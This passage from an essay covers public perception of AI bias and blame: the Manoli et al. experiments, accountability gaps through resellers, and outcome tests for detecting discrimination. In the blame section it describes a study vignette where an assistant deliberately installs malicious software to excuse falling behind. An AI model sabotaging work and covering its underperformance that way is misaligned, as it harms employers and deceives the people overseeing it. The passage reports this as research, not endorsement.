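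The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats any attempt to remove discrimination from a model as ideological bias that makes the model less accurate. In response to the dialect results, for example, a developer might train a model to stop recommending worse jobs to people who write in African American English. This would steer the model's output, but few people would say it made the model less accurate.

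### Who gets the blame

Public accountability works only if blame reaches those who can fix the problem, but people seem to spread it widely. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) told some participants about an assistant that deliberately installs malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, and others about an assistant that installs ordinary software.

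In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. After reading about the sabotage, people thought worse of the assistant's whole group (chatbot assistants or human personal assistants), with no significant difference between the two. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal and the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the AI's sabotage lowered people's moral opinion of all AIs, but the human's did not lower their opinion of all humans. Yet people judged Ezal itself less harshly as an AI than as a human.

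Judging other chatbots by one chatbot's flaw may be partly fair, because many products run on the same few models. One dishonest secretary, by contrast, is almost no evidence about other people. But people probably don't know which products share a model, and a careful developer could lose trust because of a careless competitor's mistake. Shared blame also gives each company less reason to avoid causing a scandal. The experiments concerned imaginary sabotage, not bias or offence, though Manoli and colleagues cite 13 earlier experiments in which an AI's mistakes in government welfare programmes damaged opinions of similar AIs more than a human's mistakes damaged opinions of other humans.

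Organisations can also escape some blame when they use an algorithm. People asked about the lawsuit over biased hiring were less willing to hold the company liable when an algorithm had done the screening. Dutch citizens held public bodies less responsible only when the algorithm came from outside the organisation. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore create a gap in accountability.

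American agencies often buy language models through resellers and other intermediaries. The Office of Management and Budget acknowledges that information about a model is generally harder to get the further the vendor is from the model's developer. An agency that buys a biased model through a reseller will therefore tend to know less about what went wrong. If Americans react as the Dutch did, the agency will also face less public blame. A contract that gives the agency a right to the developer's test results would help it find out what went wrong, but would not address the reduced blame.

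### Failures that offended nobody

The public can also count something as an alignment failure when nobody has been insulted. In 2026, for example, security incidents involving AI systems led to investigations and a lawsuit. In the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, people thought worse of the chatbot, and of other chatbots, after it committed sabotage.

A security breach is easier to notice than a biased ranking. It usually leaves records that investigators can examine, and it has an identifiable victim, often with staff whose job is to look for intruders. When a screening tool ranks an applicant too low, there are no such records, no identifiable victim and no staff looking for the error. The incidents are therefore good evidence that something can count as an alignment failure without offending anybody, but they give little reason to expect the public to notice a small, steady difference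 in how a model treats people.

### Choosing a method for each kind of failure

If the man saved the conversation, his complaint about the tip in his cleaner's reference proves that the chatbot wrote those words and that at least one reader found them demeaning. It may also reveal a kind of failure that the company hadn't thought to look for. But it can't show how often the chatbot slanders people from that region, or whether it treats people from other regions better.

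The company could find out how other people read the tip by including it in a survey that hides the models' names and has enough participants from the region to report their answers separately. The survey could show whether the man's reaction was unusual and whether readers find the company's chatbot more demeaning than its competitors'. It could not show whether a factual claim is true, and it would miss a prejudice that appears only across many answers, since each answer might look harmless on its own.

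An outcome test can detect that kind of prejudice. The company could run 1,000 invented applications through its screening tool twice, changing only where the applicant comes from. If the tool shortlisted 400 applicants from elsewhere and 340 from the region, the gap would be 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 10 points even if the analysis ignored the pairing. This would count as evidence of bias even if nobody was offended or had read the applications.

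The company would still have to decide what to vary, and it might test region but never think of dialect. It would also have to decide which differences are wrong. That is easy for a cleaning job, because where someone comes from has nothing to do with how well they clean. It is much harder for a political question, where giving both sides equal space can mean treating a well-supported claim and a baseless one alike. The company with three complaints about its screening tool has a simple case. It can test region and, if it finds a gap, search its records for the other 297 applicants.
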